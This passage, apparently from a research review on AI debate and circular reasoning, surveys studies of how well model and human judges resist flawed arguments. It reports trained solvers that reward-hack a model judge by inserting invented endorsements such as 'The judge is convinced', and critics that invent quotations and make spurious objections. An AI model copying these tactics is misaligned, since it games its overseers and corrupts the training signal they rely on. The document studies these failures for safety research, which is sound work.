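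This screening is almost the opposite of that used in the detective debates. Shen and colleagues kept arguments whose fault a model could recognise, which probably makes judges look more resistant than they are. Liu and colleagues kept debates that had changed a model's mind, so their results probably understate judges' resistance.

The test also lacks a control for repetition, which is especially important for circular arguments. A model that accepts the false claim in the second or third round has already received it several times, and the repetition alone may have changed its answer. The researchers could have checked this by repeating the claim three more times, without any argument, to another copy of the model. By the Bayesian standard, a purely circular argument deserves no more weight than such repetition. If models accepted the claim more often after the circular argument, the difference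 would measure how much undeserved weight they gave it.

A debate judge is also in a harder position than these models, which had already learned that the right answer was oxygen and could use that to reject any argument for silicon, good or bad. Judges in AI debates will often know much less about the question than the debaters, so they will have to rely more on the quality of the arguments.

### Justices who let a concession pass

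In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play US Supreme Court justices so that lawyers could practise answering their questions. In one test of whether the models notice an error as an argument unfolds, the researchers altered an advocate's latest answer to include one of ten flaws, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause or misstating what a justice had said. They then checked whether the simulated justice's next question challenged the flaw.

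The best models caught more than 80% of the errors for seven of the ten types of flaw. All of them struggled with misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. Models did better when instructed to pick at even small errors in logic, which suggests that similar instructions might help a debate judge. However, these figures cover only flawed answers, and a judge who looks for faults everywhere will also challenge sound arguments.

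None of the ten flaws is circular reasoning. The closest are probably the two that involve the justices, misstating a justice's point and ignoring it. As with a circular argument, the judge can detect them only by comparing the latest statement with something said earlier. The best models fell short of 80% on three flaws, two of which concern numbers and samples, so they must have reached 80% on at least one of the two involving the justices.

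The models did far worse on another test that depends on remembering what came before. The researchers had the advocate switch to arguing for the other side. A real justice would surely remark on this, but the models did so less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are too agreeable to confront someone. If so, a model might notice a circular argument without mentioning it, and anyone who read only its questions would conclude that it had missed the fault.

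The same reluctance would matter less in a debate, where the judge has to reject one side anyway. But the moot-court flaws were always in the answer just before the justice spoke. The researchers could test circularity in the same way by making an advocate rely on a disputed claim early in the hearing, then defend it several turns later with the conclusion it was meant to support. A simulated justice would then have to remember how the argument began to catch the error.

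## Judges' accuracy when debaters try to win

In the experiments below, a debater or critic can usually object to the other side's reasoning, unlike in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, where nobody could object to a fallacy. The researchers didn't plant circular arguments in any of these experiments, so the results measure judging in general, but they show how much an opponent protects a judge from being misled.

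### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One dispute was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aviation or only supported exploratory research. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy version, a single copy defended one of the statements and answered the participant's questions.

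Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy under consultancy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, although people became more confident.

The improvement after debate is statistically reliable, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Some of the improvement may have come from people who guessed both times, since guessing again would tend to move a group that started at 41% towards 50%. The consultancy group started near 50% and could not have benefited from this.

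People's confidence after a debate was a useful sign of whether they were right. Among people who judged these debates or took part in group discussions, 61% were right after reading the debate. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of the whole group were that confident.

The results for language models were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
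|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues think the larger models had little to gain because the relevant facts were probably in their training data.

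The researchers also instructed models to hold a general belief about each subject, and this belief was false in half the cases. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. But the researchers told models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so a model that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

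An opponent can protect a judge by supplying evidence or by exposing a fault in the other side's reasoning. Earlier experiments suggest that the evidence matters a great deal, since debate has helped more consistently when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, according to Carro and colleagues. Higher accuracy after a debate therefore only weakly suggests that judges recognise bad reasoning, because they may have relied on evidence a debater supplied, such as a photograph of a cracked beam.

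### Training without an opponent

Carro and colleagues told their debaters to win but did not train them to. Training is a harder test for the judge, because a model rewarded for the judge's approval can gradually learn what the judge misses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using a model judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

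In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit errors in how it is scored instead of getting better at the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could reduce it. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model with rewards that come from another model's judgements.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which saw the solution and wrote a short argument against it. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. The researchers did not train the judge, and they used the correct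 answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising even after the solver's accuracy had begun to fall. With a critic, approval rose less and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point advantage is small, and Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

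The solver without a critic also learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In a version with a weakened judge, one of these comments was "The judge is convinced". Meanwhile, the normal judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

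Adding a critic prevented this behaviour, though the solver still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The researchers do not fully understand why debate helped, but it may be because a fake endorsement is of little use when a real critic is about to speak.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and also quibbled about the wording of problems, though the quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes.

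In preliminary trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

They compare their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Debate training can therefore improve a solver's answers while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. The Wells experiment used easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve.

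Kenton and colleagues found that the judge was easier to fool when it could not reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against this weaker judge, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy considerably, to nearly that of the normal judge without a reply.

A critic with these incentives might also learn to call sound arguments circular. Suppose it made that accusation against 90% of circular arguments and 80% of sound ones. The accusation alone would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so a judge should give it almost no weight until they check it.

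### Whether the judge checks

Judges differ in whether they check objections or only note them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

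The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models, using a score that gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no reliable difference.

Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Without a critic, hearing the proposer defend a solution made judges more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was an exception because it leaned toward rejecting solutions before it read any arguments.

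A judge who tends to agree with the only speaker would probably also endorse a circular argument like the one for the footbridge.

Elasky and colleagues find that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its statement as a claim to verify. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked solutions far less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to report its disagreement as if it were testimony. Neither condition held in these pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add a mathematics test and conclude that the judge must be above a certain level of capability.

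In Elasky and colleagues' study, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from a reply, but their critic had learned to bluff, which gave the solver something to correct. Elasky and colleagues' critic had no such training and was free to agree.

### Two near-circles in published transcripts

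Kenton and colleagues published sample transcripts from their training runs, and two contain something close to circular reasoning. The first is from a solver that had no critic. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

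The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and that the secretary would type it first. Any combination of letters 1 to 7 could still be on the pile, so it counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or already be typed, which makes *k* + 2 possibilities. Adding these over all 128 combinations gives 704.

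After reaching 128, the solver added a comment that the critic "can't find flaws" and others in which the judge praises its logic. The reasoning resembles this loop, with each arrow again standing for "because":

the answer is right → the judge approves of it → the answer is right

A judge's approval is evidence for an answer if the judge has examined it. Here the solver invented the approval, apparently because it was confident of the answer, so the approval is not additional evidence that the answer is correct.

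The real judge ruled in the solver's favour, but its assessment does not mention the invented comments endorsing the answer. It mostly repeated the solver's steps, and it got one of them wrong by putting letter 9 at the end of the order instead of the beginning. This judge would probably have accepted the answer without the invented comments.

In the second transcript, the judge assumes the conclusion. The problem is to find the smallest whole number *n* for which *n* and its second to eighth roots, rounded down, are all different. The solver, which was told to give a wrong answer, showed that its method found no solution and then answered 1024 anyway.

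The judge tested 1024 and found a contradiction in its working. It then stated, without evidence, that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem, and inferred that its check must be wrong. It used the claim it was checking to dismiss evidence against that claim.

The check did contain a mistake. The judge had rounded the eighth root of 1024 down to 1 instead of 2. But the seventh root also rounds down to 2, so 1024 fails the test, and the judge rejected the answer. The unsupported assumption did no harm because it led the judge to recalculate. If the judge had dropped the check instead, it would have accepted a wrong answer using only that answer as evidence.

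Both transcripts illustrate behaviour the researchers wanted to describe, so they do not show how common such reasoning is. Neither judge faced an opponent who could point out the reasoning.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An opposing debater protects the judge less if it cannot find the flaw in an argument. Brown-Cohen and two co-authors (2025) study recursive debates, in which the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones until they reach one the judge can easily settle. These debates are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find without an impractical amount of work.

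For example, suppose a debater defends the footbridge with 100 calculations, all of which must be right. The opponent has good reason to think the bridge is unsafe but cannot tell which calculation is wrong. If only one is wrong and the opponent challenges one at random, the challenge has a 99% chance of failing. If each calculation looks 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%, so a judge who finds every step convincing can be badly wrong about the conclusion.

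Brown-Cohen and co-authors propose prover–estimator debate as a remedy. One debater proposes the smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each one is, so the estimator can express doubt without having to identify the false claim. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to debate this way about long texts, using questions with checkable answers. They found misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

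A loop is much easier to expose. The opponent can list each claim with its reason and follow the reasons from claim to claim. With 100 claims and one reason for each, the opponent needs at most 100 steps to find out whether a chain returns to an earlier claim. The opponent doesn't need to know anything about bridges, and the judge can check the objection by rereading the transcript.

This suggests that loops are less dangerous than obfuscated arguments. Training might also discourage loops if debaters lose whenever their opponents expose one. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' solver did not rely on fake endorsements when it faced a real critic.

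Exposing a circular argument is not always this simple, though. Someone has to recognise when a claim is repeated in different words. The opponent must also consider whether the claim has independent support. It cannot prove that none exists, but it can ask for some.

The judge must also understand the objection and give it the right weight. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. This result concerns mathematical errors in general, but it shows that a critic may recognise a flaw and still fail to convince the judge.

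In another transcript, the judge understood the critic's objection. The solver had calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that the quantities involved could never reach, and the critic explained this in under 100 words. The judge confirmed the objection with its own calculation and rejected the solution. An objection to a circular argument could be just as short and would need no algebra, but the judge would still have to see why the circularity matters. Someone who thinks the engineer is a good judge of bridges may regard the objection as a technicality.

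### Juries and shared mistakes

Carro and colleagues discuss a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Systematic errors are those that judges tend to make in the same circumstances, so they do not average out.

A simple calculation shows why diversity matters. The table gives the chance that a jury's majority verdict is right.

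| Individual judges | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% accurate, with independent errors | 65% | 72% | 80% |
| 65% accurate, all making the same errors | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 40% accurate, with independent errors | 40% | 35% | 29% |

In the second row, the extra votes add no information, so treating them as separate opinions would be double counting. The third row represents an argument that fools most judges, as a well-disguised circular argument might. Adding more judges of the same kind makes the verdict more likely to be wrong. Debaters in training will tend to find such arguments because they win. Voudouris and colleagues therefore hold that a jury must be robust to the worst claims a dishonest debater could use, not just accurate on average.

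Voting helped people in Carro and colleagues' experiments. When the researchers combined individual judgements into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. The percentages imply 72 groups, so the two methods differed by only two groups after the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as people who discussed the debate in groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading it and 62.2% after talking about it.

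The researchers also formed panels of language-model judges and used instructions to give a narrow majority of each panel either a true or a false belief about the subject. The judges read the debate and then discussed it. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
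| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, this happened even though the correct minority was slightly more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, but it was statistically reliable only in panels of seven. The diverse judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

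Requiring agreement lowered accuracy. In three-judge uniform panels where most judges began with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% before the discussion to 81.9% after it. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve any of the methods compared.

A judge who notices a circular argument might be in a minority of this kind. Discussion should help that judge, who can show the others exactly where the argument returns to its starting point. But if the others mainly follow the majority, an independent vote at least ensures that the judge's view counts. These panels disagreed about facts, and an experiment with deliberately planted circular arguments would show whether one judge can persuade a group more easily when the fault can be demonstrated.

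Errors that judges share also matter for plans to rely on debate in practice. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that relies on debate training to make an AI system honest. Elasky and colleagues summarise the argument as requiring debate to provide a trustworthy reward signal, along with further assumptions about training and obfuscated arguments.

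If that signal comes from human judgements, the safety case depends on the quality of those judgements. Occasional random mistakes would mostly slow training. But if people consistently accepted a certain kind of circular argument, each round of training would reward debaters for using it.
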